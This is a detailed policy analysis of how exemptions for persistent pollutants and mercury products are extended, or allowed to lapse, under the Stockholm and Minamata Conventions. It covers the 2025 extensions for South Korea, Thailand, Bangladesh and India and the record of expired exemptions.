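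All these rules favour expiry, and an exemption expires if its holder does nothing. But once a draft decision to extend it reaches the meeting, consensus favours the applicant, because opponents have to object to stop the decision. A delegation that is undecided, badly briefed or absent does not block it.

### Why a party might not object

The COPs granted every request they decided in 2025, so no government has yet used its power to block an extension. The European Union's handling of South Korea's request suggests some reasons why governments have held back.

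An extension applies only to the party that asked for it. Companies in other countries get no extra time, and other governments can continue to ban the chemical at home. The EU cited this limit, and the request's compliance with the review process, as reasons for accepting South Korea's request, according to a passage from the decision on its negotiating position reproduced on EU Monitor, a website that follows European legislation. Compliance is a weak test of need, because a party can follow the procedure without having a good case. But when the treaty sets no standard for the case itself, procedure is one of the few things other governments can readily check.

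Governments also expect to need support for their own requests. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) recommended that the EU support South Korea because the country needed more time to phase out the foams. It also proposed that the EU seek additional exemptions for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins in defence and aerospace, with some lasting until 2041 and those for spare parts until 2046. The Commission did not connect the two, and it may simply have found South Korea's case convincing. Still, a party asking the COP for its own exemptions has an obvious reason not to start the meeting by blocking another party's.

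The EU had considered making the same request as South Korea. In April 2024, European officials discussed an industry expert's estimate that between 4,700 and 11,800 fixed foam systems in the EU had not yet switched to PFOA-free foam. The European Commission noted that the estimate was unverified. With many of its own operators struggling to meet a deadline, the EU would have found it hard to argue that South Korea's operators should have met theirs.

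Objecting also has drawbacks for the government that does it. The COP normally meets in public, so everyone would know which delegation had forced another country to stop using a product, and the applicant could retaliate on a later issue. The benefit, less pollution from one country for a few years, would be spread across the world. Preparing a convincing objection takes work too. Only five parties sent information on South Korea's requests during the long comment period, and one of them was the EU.

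The power to block an extension may still discourage parties from applying. When the Commission listed the drawbacks of requesting an extension for the EU, the first was that it would set a precedent, as no party had ever asked for one. The others were practical. Officials were meeting on 17 April 2024, only eleven days before the deadline, and the EU could change its own law only after the COP had decided. The COP was due to end on 9 May 2025 and the EU's exemption on 4 July, which left eight weeks to change the law.

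The Commission also described how the EU could act without the COP, by temporarily raising its legal limit for traces of PFOA in firefighting foam. This would cover foams containing PFOA only as an impurity. The EU did not request an extension. Its officials' list of drawbacks does not include the risk of a refusal, so the tight timetable and the reluctance to go first may have mattered more than the fear of a veto. But a government that expects a refusal has little reason to apply, and the record of requests would not show its decision not to.

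## The first extension requests, all granted in 2025

Before 2025, neither convention's COP had decided whether to extend an exemption. That year the two COPs received requests from four countries and granted them all. South Korea wanted more time for two kinds of firefighting foam under the Stockholm Convention. Thailand, Bangladesh and India wanted more time for mercury products under the Minamata Convention, though Bangladesh and India received less than they had asked for.

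### South Korea's firefighting foam

South Korea had two exemptions for foam used to fight liquid-fuel fires, one for foam containing PFOA and one for foam containing PFOS. Both covered foam in installed systems, fixed or mobile, and were due to expire on 2 June 2026.

According to the Stockholm Convention's record, the secretariat circulated South Korea's requests and its reports on why it still needed the exemptions on 8 May 2024. Parties had until 28 October to send other information. Guatemala replied first, on 1 July, followed by Nigeria, Myanmar and the European Union. Peru's reply is dated 30 October, after the deadline, but the COP took note of it with the rest.

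South Korea then revised its requests, so the five parties that commented had done so on an earlier version. The secretariat sent parties the revised version on 10 December, and South Korea supplied more information on 27 December. Under the official timetable, parties should have had the complete file by 28 November. The secretariat sent out its report on 24 January 2025, four weeks after South Korea's last submission.

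South Korea's late revision weakens one of the EU's reasons for accepting the extension, which was that South Korea had complied with the review process. No rule forbids a late revision, and a government that learns something new should be able to correct its request. But the round of outside comments is the main advantage of the Stockholm procedure over the Minamata one, and the first time it was used, the comments came too early to cover the final request.

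In decision SC-12/1, COP-12 extended both exemptions by four years, to 2 June 2030, though it could have allowed five. According to the decision, the COP agreed to South Korea's requests, so South Korea probably asked for four years, at least in the revised version. The annexes' existing conditions on this kind of foam continue to apply. The decision covered only foam, so South Korea's exemption for PFOA in semiconductor manufacturing kept its June 2026 end date.

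South Korea may request another extension, because the Stockholm Convention does not limit how many a country can receive. If the COP keeps meeting every two years, its last meeting before June 2030 will be in spring 2029, so South Korea would have to apply by spring 2028, less than two years into the first extension.

### Thailand's one factory in forty-five

Thailand was the first to request an extension under the Minamata Convention. Its letter reached the secretariat on 25 July 2025, fourteen weeks before COP-6 opened. The Minamata Convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025) reproduces the letter and its attachments.

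Thailand asked to extend its exemptions for six product categories by five years. Four were types of lamp: compact fluorescent lamps, fluorescent tubes, the thin lamps that light some electronic displays, and high-pressure mercury vapour lamps. The other two were switches and relays, and non-electronic measuring devices such as thermometers and blood-pressure gauges. Thailand did not ask to extend its exemption for topical antiseptics.

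Most of Thailand's case concerned its own laws, which did not yet include regulations to stop companies from making or importing the products. In March 2024 the Thai Industrial Standards Institute had announced a standard restricting mercury in products. It had also sought public comment on a draft regulation that would make the standard compulsory for electrical equipment, and had notified the World Trade Organization. Thailand planned to study the regulation's effects for two years, create new customs codes, hold a second public hearing and improve its testing laboratories before issuing the regulation.

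Mercury vapour lamps raised a separate legal problem. Thailand could limit the mercury content of the other lamps and the switches under a 1968 law on industrial standards. But a mercury vapour lamp cannot work without mercury, so a limit of zero would make no sense as a product standard, and the law does not allow the government to ban the product outright. Officials would have to find another legal route, and they wanted the study's results first.

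Evidence in the file also suggests that Thailand still depended very little on mercury. Officials searched a government database for 2017 to 2024 and found 45 factories involved in making electrical switches and fluorescent lamps. Only one used mercury as a raw material, to make lamps. The country's Food and Drug Administration found 123 registrations for electronic thermometers and none for mercury ones. For blood-pressure gauges, it found one registration for a mercury gauge, six for electronic gauges and two for mechanical ones.

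Thailand nevertheless asked for permission to make, import and export mercury thermometers and blood-pressure gauges until the end of 2030. Its plan for banning them began with a study and ended with publication of the ban in the official gazette. A note allowed the government to change the timetable as required.

The evidence had gaps. Thai customs codes do not separate products by mercury content, so officials could not tell how many mercury products the country imported. Licensing records listed four manufacturers and fourteen importers of fluorescent tubes, but Thailand did not explain why it had four licensed manufacturers when only one factory used mercury. Some may have held licences they no longer used.

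Thailand seems to have needed the extension mainly to finish writing its ban. The Minamata Convention requires governments to stop these products being made or traded, so without a law in force, a single importer could have put Thailand in breach from January 2026. But the ban was unfinished because the government had been slow. If one factory in 45 used mercury and no company had a mercury thermometer registered, an earlier ban would have cost Thai industry very little.

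### Bangladesh and India

Bangladesh sent its request by the secretariat's deadline of 8 September 2025 and resubmitted it a week later with technical updates. The request is in a second Minamata Convention document with the same title as Thailand's, *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025).

Bangladesh asked to extend its exemptions for nine product categories until 2030. It asked only to import batteries, mercury vapour lamps and measuring devices, but to import, manufacture and export products in the other six categories, which included pesticides and skin-lightening creams with more than one part per million of mercury.

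In a justification of about a page, Bangladesh explained that it had joined the convention expecting technical and financial help, which would have allowed it to phase out the products by 2025. It had applied to the Specific International Programme, the convention's own small fund for developing countries, for money to assess its stocks of mercury products and promote alternatives, but competition was intense and it received none. It now planned to look for other funding, survey the mercury products it made and traded, and test alternatives.

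The COP must take into account the availability of alternatives, but Bangladesh stated that it lacked information on this because it could not afford the research. It also reported that it had too little data on mercury stocks and discarded products, and that safe storage and disposal remained a challenge.

This was candid, and it is hard to blame a poor country for not carrying out a survey that nobody would pay for. But Bangladesh requested nearly everything because it did not know what it could do without, and the file gave other governments almost no way to judge how many of the nine categories it needed.

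India's request came last, in a conference room paper, a type of document that delegations circulate at the meeting itself. In August the Minamata Convention secretariat had said it would publish any request received by 8 September as an information document, as it did with Bangladesh's, so India probably missed that deadline. India asked for five more years for six categories, telling the COP that it needed the time to apply the phase-out in rural and remote regions.

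Mercury-free medical devices were already on sale in at least some Indian cities. The Zero Mercury Working Group (2022) collected prices for mercury and mercury-free devices from wholesalers and retailers in Delhi, Mumbai and Ambala. This survey does not refute India's argument, because prices in those cities do not show what a village clinic can buy or afford.

A bigger problem is that the argument does not match what India requested. A rural clinic did not need an extension to keep using the mercury thermometers it already had, though one that needed new thermometers would have had a reason to ask for continued supply. But India asked to make and export mercury products as well as import them, and it did not limit its request to rural areas.

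### The dispute in Geneva

*Minamata COP-6 Highlights* (Ripley, Laurens et al., 2025) describes a heated debate when the three countries presented their requests on 4 November 2025. The African Group, which negotiates for the African parties, suggested that the requests did not meet the convention's criteria and wanted the COP to refer the three countries to the Implementation and Compliance Committee. Switzerland, Uruguay and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed. Several other delegates also doubted that the requests met the criteria.

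The African Group had some standing to object, because five African countries had product exemptions due to end that December and none had asked for more time.

The COP elects the compliance committee's fifteen members by region, and the committee works with parties that are struggling to meet their obligations. Referral might have led to an outcome like Mexico's at the same meeting. Mexico could not stop using mercury in chlorine production by the end of 2025 and had no exemption. The committee welcomed Mexico's plan for complying and recommended that it finish by 2028, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

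Referral without an extension would also have amounted to a refusal, because the three countries' exemptions were due to expire on 31 December, eight weeks after the debate, and the COP would not meet again until 2027. All three would have entered 2026 without permission for the products. Like Mexico, they would have been formally in breach but working through a plan with the committee. For the African Group, the advantage would have been that the countries were under some supervision. An extension brings none, because the COP does not check whether a party carries out the plan in its request.

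The United States argued that the COP should decide the requests itself. It had the better legal argument, because Article 6 gives the power to extend exemptions to the COP and does not mention the committee. It may also have had an interest in that outcome, since it could later ask the COP for more time for its own chlorine production.

NRDC worried that later applicants would cite whatever the COP accepted in its first cases as precedent. The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), a coalition of campaign groups, objected to the requests themselves. In a statement in IPEN's *Interventions*, its co-chair Yuyun Ismawati argued that the countries seeking exemptions had had more than enough time in the twelve years since governments adopted the convention. She also said that many other countries had already stopped using mercury in the listed products, and that some of those seeking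 exemptions had received international funding to phase it out.

The point about time is strong for all three applicants. The point about money is weaker, because Ismawati did not say which countries had received funding, and Bangladesh had told the COP that its application to the convention's fund had failed.

Ismawati also made the more serious allegation that some countries were importing mercury under exemptions while exporting mercury to places where small-scale miners use it to extract gold. She named no countries and gave no figures, so the claim is hard to assess. But it led to a practical proposal that countries with exemptions should disclose where their mercury came from and who was importing it. The Minamata Convention's new timeline for extension requests does not require this.

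The COP's president, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, responded to the disagreement by asking the three countries to consult the others and see whether they could reach consensus. He also set up a small group under a Czech delegate, Eva Šalplachtová, to draft the procedure that the African Group had called for to handle future requests. On Friday, 7 November, both groups brought their results to the full meeting, and the COP adopted them without further discussion.

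### What the bargaining changed

The COP approved narrower extensions than the countries had requested. In Decision MC-6/7, the Minamata Convention's parties welcomed revised requests from two of the three countries, which had supplied more information on the criteria. The decision does not name the two, but they were almost certainly Bangladesh and India, because Thailand received exactly the six categories it had requested in July.

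Bangladesh gave up the most. It asked for nine categories in September and seven by the debate on 4 November, and received four, all for import only. India went from six categories to four but kept the right to manufacture and export. The table shows the result for each product, based on the Minamata Convention's register. "Ended" means that the country's exemption expired at the end of 2025. A dash means that the country had not registered one.

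| Product | Bangladesh | India | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Import only, to 2030 | Ended | – |
| Switches and relays | Import only, to 2028 | To 2030 | To 2030 |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | Ended | Ended | To 2030 |
| Fluorescent tubes | Ended | Ended | To 2030 |
| Lamps for electronic displays | Ended | Ended | To 2030 |
| Mercury vapour lamps | Import only, to 2027 | To 2030 | To 2030 |
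| Cosmetics | Ended | Ended | – |
| Pesticides and biocides | Import only, to 2030 | Ended | – |
| Topical antiseptics | Import only, to 2030 | To 2030 | Ended |
| Non-electronic measuring devices | Ended | To 2030 | To 2030 |

The list of products in the Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6* (2025) matches the register.

Cosmetics were probably the most important product dropped. Skin-lightening creams put mercury directly on people's bodies, and the African Group had proposed stronger action against them at COP-6. Dropping cosmetics removed the contradiction between Bangladesh's written request to keep making the creams until 2030 and its statement that same week in favour of the African Group's proposal.

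Bangladesh also accepted earlier end dates for two products. The convention does not appear to let the COP shorten an extension on its own initiative, so Bangladesh presumably put these dates in its revised request. Both dates are final because an exemption can be extended only once.

Losing the right to manufacture may matter less to Bangladesh than it appears, because the country had not yet surveyed what it produced. The right to export is of limited use to India and Thailand because almost every other party must now refuse these products. The two countries' lawful customers abroad are mostly each other, Bangladesh and countries outside the convention.

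The objecting countries also obtained a timeline for later requests. The COP adopted it and noted that every other product exemption from the 2020 phase-out dates would end that December.

Switzerland and Uruguay could probably have obtained more, because under the consensus rule a formal objection from either one could have stopped all three extensions. China blocked a decision this way in another dispute that week. It refused to accept that manufacturers could feasibly make vinyl chloride, an ingredient of PVC plastic, without mercury. The parties had to postpone the question to COP-7, although most of those who spoke had supported a phase-out.

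Nobody has publicly explained why the objectors settled. One possible reason is that the African Group's main goal at COP-6 was a global phase-out of dental amalgam, which needed broad support. India had doubts about the cost and quality of the alternatives to amalgam, and blocking its extension would not have helped win its support. But no published account links the two negotiations, and the African Group may have considered shorter lists and a proper procedure a reasonable result.

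The record of the countries' final requests is poor. Decision MC-6/7 extends the exemptions "as requested" and refers to document UNEP/MC/COP.6/28 for the requests. In August 2026, nine months after the decision, the convention's register still marked that document "to be issued". The register shows which products the extensions cover, but not the extra evidence that Bangladesh and India gave to persuade the doubters.

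### How the evidence compares with the criteria

Thailand did reasonably well on two of the three matters that the Minamata COP must take into account: its plans for ending its need for the exemption and its handling of mercury waste. It listed the regulations it had drafted and the steps that remained. It also described its existing rules for industrial and household toxic waste, and admitted that smaller local authorities lacked the staff and knowledge to apply them.

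Thailand made the weakest case on alternatives. It argued that alternatives to several products needed more testing for efficiency and accuracy, but by its own figures, its medical regulator had already registered well over a hundred electronic thermometers. Thailand also offered no test results or examples of alternatives that had failed.

The lamps are an even clearer case, because the alternatives to be considered under the convention include products with less mercury as well as products with none. Thailand's exemption covers compact fluorescent lamps of up to 30 watts with more than 5 milligrams of mercury. The convention still allowed similar lamps with less mercury until at least the end of 2025, according to the product list in the Minamata Convention (2025) compilation of COP-6 decisions. Thailand did not explain why its manufacturers and importers could not have switched to those.

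The extension lets Thailand keep making the higher-mercury lamps until 2030, although the parties have since set phase-out dates of 2025 to 2027 for the lower-mercury ones. If those dates bind Thailand, in 2028 a Thai factory could lawfully make a 36-watt tube with the older halophosphate phosphor coating if it contained 12 milligrams of mercury, but not if it contained 8. This is because the lower-mercury tube falls under a newer entry in the annex, to which the extension does not apply. A condition requiring Thailand to apply the newer limits would have prevented this mismatch, but the COP attached no conditions to any of the three extensions.

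Bangladesh's original request would have failed any serious test of evidence, because it gave no information on alternatives and its plan was largely to find out what it needed to phase out. Within days of the debate, Bangladesh had apparently found that it could do without five of the nine categories. The revised request contained more information, and the shorter list suggests that Bangladesh had by then worked out which products mattered most to it. This is a point in favour of the pressure it faced in Geneva.

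India based its case on supplying rural areas, which could justify some continued imports or production of thermometers, but less clearly five more years of exports.

None of this makes the decision unlawful, because the COP did not have to find that any country had proved its case. In Decision MC-6/7, the COP took note of the requests, welcomed the additional information and granted the extensions without explaining why the evidence was sufficient.

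The silence probably made agreement easier, since the African Group did not have to endorse arguments it had rejected three days earlier. But it gives future applicants little guidance. A government applying in 2029 could reasonably conclude that a weak first draft does no harm, because it can drop products and add evidence after the meeting begins. It might even ask for more than it needs to leave room for concessions.

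Thailand's experience supports the same conclusion. Its request was the earliest and most detailed of the three, and it made no concessions. Yet several pages of its file give the end of the requested extension as 2023, an obvious mistake, since the covering request gives 2030. An expert reviewer would probably have caught the error, and might then have asked why a country with one factory using mercury needed five years for six categories.

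Ripley and colleagues report that some observers at COP-6 worried that five more years would "undermine the purpose of the Convention". The practical damage is probably modest, because eleven of the fourteen parties with exemptions did not ask for an extension, and the three that did must stop by 2030 at the latest. Under the Stockholm Convention, however, South Korea's exemption for foam could continue past 2030.

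### Requests for the 2027 meetings

The Stockholm Convention's record of extension requests lists only South Korea's. If the next COP takes place in spring 2027, two years after the last, the deadline for new requests passed in spring 2026. Argentina's exemption for PFOA in semiconductor manufacturing ends in April 2028, and the 2027 meeting is likely to be the last one before then. Argentina will therefore probably lose the exemption unless the COP agrees to consider a late request.

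Parties to the Minamata Convention still have time to request extensions. COP-6 scheduled the next meeting for 14–18 June 2027, but the Zero Mercury Working Group's *Seventh Conference of the Parties of the Minamata Convention on Mercury* gives the dates as 6–10 September. The final deadline for requests would be mid-April for a June meeting or early July for a September one.

Few parties have a reason to use the new timeline. The exemptions from the 2020 phase-out dates have either ended or already received the one extension allowed. The countries with exemptions for chlorine production can wait until the COP expected in 2029, so the timeline probably won't be seriously tested before then.

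## Exemptions that have lapsed

Most exemptions end without anyone asking for more time. By the end of 2025, 56 specific exemptions had ended under the Stockholm Convention, and the COP had received no request to extend any of them. Under the Minamata Convention, ten of the thirteen parties with product exemptions let all of them expire on 31 December 2025. The registers give a fairly complete record of when exemptions ended, but much less evidence about whether companies and farmers stopped using the chemicals.

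### 56 endings under the Stockholm Convention

The total comes from the Stockholm Convention's list of expired exemptions. It counts each party once per chemical, so Viet Nam's registration for twelve uses of PFOS counts as one. PFOS has two rows in the table because the parties replaced its list of permitted uses in 2019.

| Chemical | Parties | When the exemptions ended | How they ended |
|---|---|---|---|
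| Aldrin, dieldrin, heptachlor, hexachlorobenzene | 0 | May 2009 | No party had registered |
| Chlordane | 3 | May 2009 | Date passed |
| Mirex | 2 | May 2009 | Date passed |
| DDT, for making the pesticide dicofol | 2 | May 2009 | Date passed |
| Lindane | 4 | 2012–2019 | One withdrawal; date passed for three |
| Two older groups of brominated flame retardants | 5 | 2015 (Viet Nam's entry has no date) | Date passed |
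| Endosulfan | 4 | 2014–2019 | Date passed |
| HBCD | 7 | 2017–2021 | Date passed |
| Pentachlorophenol | 1 | December 2021 | Date passed |
| DecaBDE, some uses | 6 | December 2023 | Date passed |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2 | December 2023 | Date passed |
| PFOS, 2009 list of uses | 11 | 2013–2019 | Date passed |
| PFOS, 2019 list of uses | 2 | December 2025 | Date passed |
| PFOA, some uses | 6 | 2023–2025 | Date passed |
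| Polychlorinated naphthalenes | 1 | November 2025 | Date passed |

Only 24 of the convention's 186 parties held these exemptions. China had eight and Viet Nam six, a quarter of the total between them.

Nigeria was the only party to give up an exemption early and permanently. In June 2011 it registered to use lindane against head lice and scabies, explaining that it had no alternative. Sixteen months later it withdrew the registration and sent the secretariat a list of alternatives.

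The Stockholm Convention's *Withdrawal from the Register of specific exemptions* lists three other withdrawals, but each time the party replaced the old registration with a new one. Japan did this twice, for recycled materials containing flame retardants. Brazil withdrew its exemption for PFOS in metal plating on 21 August 2015, five days before most parties' exemptions for that use ended. The replacement lasted until August 2017, and the register gives no reason for the later date. The European Union and China also sent withdrawal notices for HBCD, a flame retardant used in polystyrene insulation, but these seem only to have confirmed end dates already fixed.

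Governments more often chose a shorter exemption at the start, by registering for less than five years. Costa Rica took a two-year exemption for endosulfan, an insecticide its coffee growers used, so that the growers could change their methods and the government could register new products. Canada registered for PFOS in metal plating only until 2013, although its exemption for another PFOS use ran until 2016.

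### How PFOS lost most of its permitted uses

PFOS is the best-documented case. When the parties to the Stockholm Convention listed it in 2009, they allowed twelve specific exemptions and eight acceptable purposes, and these two kinds of permission ended in different ways.

The twelve specific exemptions ended without any decision to remove them. In 2015 the COP noted that no party was still registered for six of them: carpets, leather and clothing, textiles and upholstery, paper and packaging, coatings, and rubber and plastics. China's registrations kept the other six open until 26 March 2019. These included metal plating, fire ant insecticides and chemicals for oil production. The COP recorded their closure later that year, in a decision reproduced by InforMEA.

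Ending an acceptable purpose requires an amendment. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Evaluation of the continued need for PFOS, its salts and PFOSF*, the COP must review whether parties still need each permitted use of PFOS. It considers national reports, data on production and use, the available alternatives and countries' capacity to switch to them. At the first review, in 2015, the COP concluded that parties might still need the acceptable purposes and kept them all.

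Before the second review, the POPRC assessed the alternatives to PFOS and made recommendations, and the secretariat wrote its own evaluation. In 2019 the COP then adopted decision SC-9/4, which changed all eight acceptable purposes:

- It removed five: photo-imaging, coatings for making semiconductors, etching of some semiconductors and ceramic filters, aviation hydraulic fluids, and certain medical devices.
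- It turned two into specific exemptions with time limits: hard-metal plating in closed-loop systems, and firefighting foam already in installed systems.
- It kept one without a time limit, bait for leaf-cutting ants, but restricted it to agriculture and to a single active ingredient, sulfluramid.

The new list took effect for most parties on 3 December 2020. Norway and Viet Nam registered exemptions for plating, and Viet Nam registered another for foam. All three ended in December 2025. The main exemption still in force is South Korea's for foam, which the COP has extended to 2030.

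The POPRC played a larger part in this than it does in individual extension requests. It could compare the alternatives for every use at once, and the COP could then end a use for all parties. But the process was slow. Ten years passed between the listing and SC-9/4, and the two converted uses remained permitted for about six more years.

The 2023 review changed no permissions. The COP encouraged parties to research alternatives and monitor sulfluramid in the environment. It also urged them not to replace PFOS in metal plating with other chemicals that have the properties of persistent organic pollutants. This concern applies to the whole record, because a company can stop using a listed chemical by switching to one that is nearly as harmful.

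Lack of supply may now be doing more than the law to end the use of PFOS for its last acceptable purpose. At a POPRC meeting covered in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025), a Chinese observer confirmed that, as of December 2023, China was not producing, importing or exporting PFOS. The International Panel on Chemical Pollution, a scientists' organisation, reported that Brazil had imported none from China in 2023 or 2024. Brazil may still have stocks, and a Dutch member of the committee pointed out that other countries might still be producing it. A Belgian member wanted to consider a time limit on the remaining acceptable purpose, which the COP can take up at its next review, in 2027.

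### The mercury exemptions that ended in 2025

Few countries ever registered for more time under the Minamata Convention. In August 2025 it had 152 parties, and 13 of them, about 9 per cent, had product exemptions (Minamata Convention, 2025). Its register shows what the ten parties without extensions could do until the end of the year.

| Party | Permission that ended on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|
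| Argentina | Make clinical thermometers |
| Botswana | Import all the listed products |
| Canada | Make, import and export certain fluorescent tubes and display lamps |
| China | Make clinical thermometers and blood-pressure gauges |
| Eswatini | Import all the listed products except cosmetics, pesticides and antiseptics |
| Ghana | Make, import and export all the listed products |
| Iran | Make, import and export lamps and switches; make and export measuring devices; import batteries |
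| Lesotho | Import all the listed products except cosmetics, pesticides and antiseptics |
| Madagascar | Import all the listed products |
| Peru | Make, import and export thermometers and blood-pressure gauges |

Six of the ten had permission to manufacture, and four could only import. The narrow registrations are probably the best guide to where an industry existed. China asked to keep making two medical devices but not to import or export them, which suggests that officials had particular factories in mind. Ghana registered for every product, more likely because it was unsure what its companies made or traded.

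If that is right, the most important exemptions to lapse were probably those for thermometers and blood-pressure gauges in China, Argentina and Peru. All three governments let them lapse at the same meeting where India and Thailand received five more years for similar products. Factories in the three countries may have converted on time, or the governments may have accepted the closure of the last production lines, but the register does not show whether either happened.

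### Which deadlines forced a change

A deadline forces a change only if someone is still using the chemical and would otherwise have continued. Of the 56 Stockholm entries, 18 include an estimate of how much the party produced or used. These estimates date from registration, so they don't show how much production or use remained when the exemption ended.

HBCD is the strongest example of a deadline that worked. The European Union reported 13,000 tonnes of HBCD a year, South Korea 1,536 and Saudi Arabia 1,125. Several governments said that builders needed the chemical to meet fire standards and that industry had no suitable replacement yet. In December 2016, China announced that it would end production, use and trade on 26 December 2021, which gave its manufacturers five years to prepare. All seven exemptions then expired, and no government asked for more time.

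The EU's exemption ended in August 2017, more than two years before those of Brazil, Czechia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, because a separate authorisation under the EU's own chemicals law expired on the same day. European companies would have faced that deadline regardless of what was listed in the Stockholm register.

Other deadlines affected substantial industries. Viet Nam estimated that it used 15,000 tonnes a year of short-chain chlorinated paraffins and related mixtures. In China, six companies were making chlordane, mostly to protect houses from termites. Mexico produced 6,800 tonnes a year of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative for utility poles, and exported almost all of it to the United States. When Mexico's exemption ended in December 2021, the plant lost its permission to produce the chemical, but the convention did not oblige the American buyers to stop using it because the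 United States was not a party.

Guatemala's endosulfan exemption is harder to interpret. The government described the insecticide as the only chemical that controlled the coffee berry borer, a beetle that damages the crop. Growers had already cut the amount they needed by 75 per cent, to about 127,000 litres a year, by spraying only infested areas. The exemption ended in December 2019, and Guatemala did not ask for an extension. The register does not show whether growers stopped using endosulfan by the deadline or ignored it. They may have found a substitute, accepted more damage, or used up old supplies.

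Some uses were already disappearing. Canada described its use of lindane medicines as minimal and planned to end it within the five years. Sri Lanka estimated its use at 137 kilograms and already restricted lindane for head lice because the insects could become resistant. In its note on PFOS in metal plating, Brazil mentioned stockpiles that companies still had to use up. Four of the original chemicals had no registered users, so their 2009 deadline affected no one.

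Other registrations were precautions. Iran registered for nine uses of PFOS while noting that it did not yet have national data. Zambia registered endosulfan for 14 kinds of crop, explaining that it would return to the insecticide if pests became resistant to the alternatives. The practice has continued, and at the 2025 POPRC meeting IPEN complained that the COP had added exemptions to that year's new listings "just in case".

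Ending a precautionary exemption is useful because it stops a government from reviving an abandoned use years later, but it is poor evidence that a deadline can end a use on which an industry depends. We can't tell how many of the 56 exemptions were precautionary and how many covered active industries, because 38 of the entries give no quantity, and those 38 include both kinds. China, for example, gave no figure for HBCD although it was producing it.

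The record also over-represents easier cases. When the COP lists a chemical, it can give a difficult use a later deadline or none, and such uses do not appear among the 56. The COP has also never refused an extension, so these cases do not show what happens when a government wants to continue a use and the other parties refuse.

### Evidence of use after expiry

Neither register has a column for what happened after an exemption ended. Viet Nam's two PFOS registrations are the closest thing to a follow-up. When it first registered, it described all twelve uses as "still in use", and those exemptions ended on 26 August 2015. When it registered again under the 2019 list, it reported still using PFOS in metal plating and firefighting foam.

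So some use of PFOS in Viet Nam probably continued after 2015, but it was not necessarily illegal. Foam and closed-loop plating remained acceptable purposes until the new list took effect, and Viet Nam could have relied on them by notifying the secretariat. The second registration does not mention carpets, paper or the other earlier uses, but this is little evidence that those uses had ended. Their exemptions had closed by then, so Viet Nam could not have registered for them even if its factories still needed them.

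A use can also continue lawfully under a different provision after its exemption ends. The Stockholm Convention's *Specific exemptions for Annex A chemicals* notes that the exemption for hexachlorobenzene as an intermediate (a chemical that a factory makes and converts into something else on the same site) is no longer available. The same use is still possible under a separate note in Annex A.

Old stocks create another gap. At the 2025 POPRC meeting, Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, pointed out that metal plating uses so little PFOS that stockpiles could last a long time after production stopped. Using them without permission would break the rules, but a small plating workshop drawing on its own supply would not show up in trade figures.

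The evidence is firmer for mercury that a country without an exemption has not necessarily stopped the banned use. Mexico's chlorine production is one example. In addition, according to national reports available by 2022, 33 of 113 reporting parties had not yet taken measures to apply the 2020 deadlines for products. Only 13 parties had product exemptions, so at least 20 of those 33 had neither an exemption nor the measures the convention required. This does not prove that 20 countries were making banned products, since some may have had no manufacturers and little trade. But the 139 parties without exemptions cannot all be assumed to have met the deadline.

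National reports are the main way to find out more, and they are incomplete. The Minamata Convention Secretariat's *Progress Report 2024* (2025) gives a reporting rate of 80 per cent, which is respectable for a young treaty but leaves out one party in five. At COP-6, parties called for money and technical help with their reports. The COP also asked every party to send a full report by 31 December 2025. The product exemptions ended that same day, so those reports cannot show whether factories in China or Peru stopped making mercury thermometers afterwards.

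The figures that governments do supply also need care. Mexico's two entries for pentachlorophenol put domestic sales at 0.02 per cent and 0.2 per cent of production. South Korea reported using 647 tonnes of decaBDE in 2016 but producing and importing only 544, which could be due to old stocks or a mistake. Dates can conflict too. According to a 2023 COP decision, also on InforMEA, Stockholm Convention exemptions for short-chain chlorinated paraffins ended on 18 December 2023, but the register lists China's exemption as running until 31 December.

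Better reporting would not solve every problem, because some governments cannot track the trade they are supposed to report. Thailand's customs codes have gaps, so a company could import mercury antiseptics in 2026, after their exemption had ended, and officials might have no record of it to report.

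## Routes by which permissions outlast the five-year limit

The uses that governments find hardest to give up are often allowed without a five-year exemption, so they rarely appear in the record of lapses. Some have a much later end date in the annex. Others continue because a government has not accepted the ban, or because the parties have not agreed when it should start. These permissions continue without extension requests, but South Korea had to document its need for firefighting foam and get the other parties' consent. It first asked for an end date of 2031 and got 2030, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

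| Route | Main case | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| A late date in the listing | Chlorinated paraffins in spare parts and defence equipment | 2041, or possibly later for some repairs |
| An exemption added at the COP | Chlorpyrifos on crops | Normally after five years |
| An amendment to a finished listing | UV-328 in aircraft | By the end of 2030 |
| Not accepting a listing | India and most Annex A chemicals | When the country accepts the listing |
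| A ban that depends on a later finding | Mercury in vinyl chloride production | Five years after the COP finds that alternatives are feasible |
| An exception left to users | Dental amalgam | No end date |

### Late dates written into the listing

Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention sets five years as the general limit, but the COP can write a different date into the annex when it lists a chemical. It did this in May 2025 for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), which manufacturers use mainly in PVC plastic and also in paints, sealants and metalworking fluids. Many of the MCCP exemptions, such as the one for conveyor belts in coal mines, seem to have the ordinary limit. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports later dates for four kinds of use:

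- paints and markings for ammunition, until 2041;
- heat-resistant coatings for space and defence equipment, until 2041;
- plastic and rubber replacement parts, until the product they repair reaches the end of its service life or until 2041, whichever comes first;
- coatings for repairing space and defence equipment, until the equipment reaches the end of its service life, with a review by the COP no later than 2041.

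Permission to use the repair coatings appears to have no fixed end date. If a military aircraft covered by the exemption entered service in 2035 and flew for thirty years, mechanics could apparently still use the coatings in the 2060s, unless the COP amended the annex after its review.

There is a practical case for these dates. An air force cannot safely switch to a coating that nobody has tested on its aircraft, and renewing the exemption every five years would mean repeating much the same argument. But a supplier with permission until 2041 has little reason to pay for the tests before the late 2030s.

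The expiry dates also change what happens when parties disagree. The COP plans to review the MCCP exemptions at COP-15, probably in 2031. If the parties don't agree then, an exemption with a 2041 expiry date will continue, because shortening it would take an amendment.

The POPRC has barely started this review. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, at the committee's autumn 2025 meeting the Indian member, Amit Raj, wanted the review to focus on adding or extending exemptions, because MCCPs have so many uses and research into substitutes is expensive. The committee postponed the terms of reference to its 2026 meeting.

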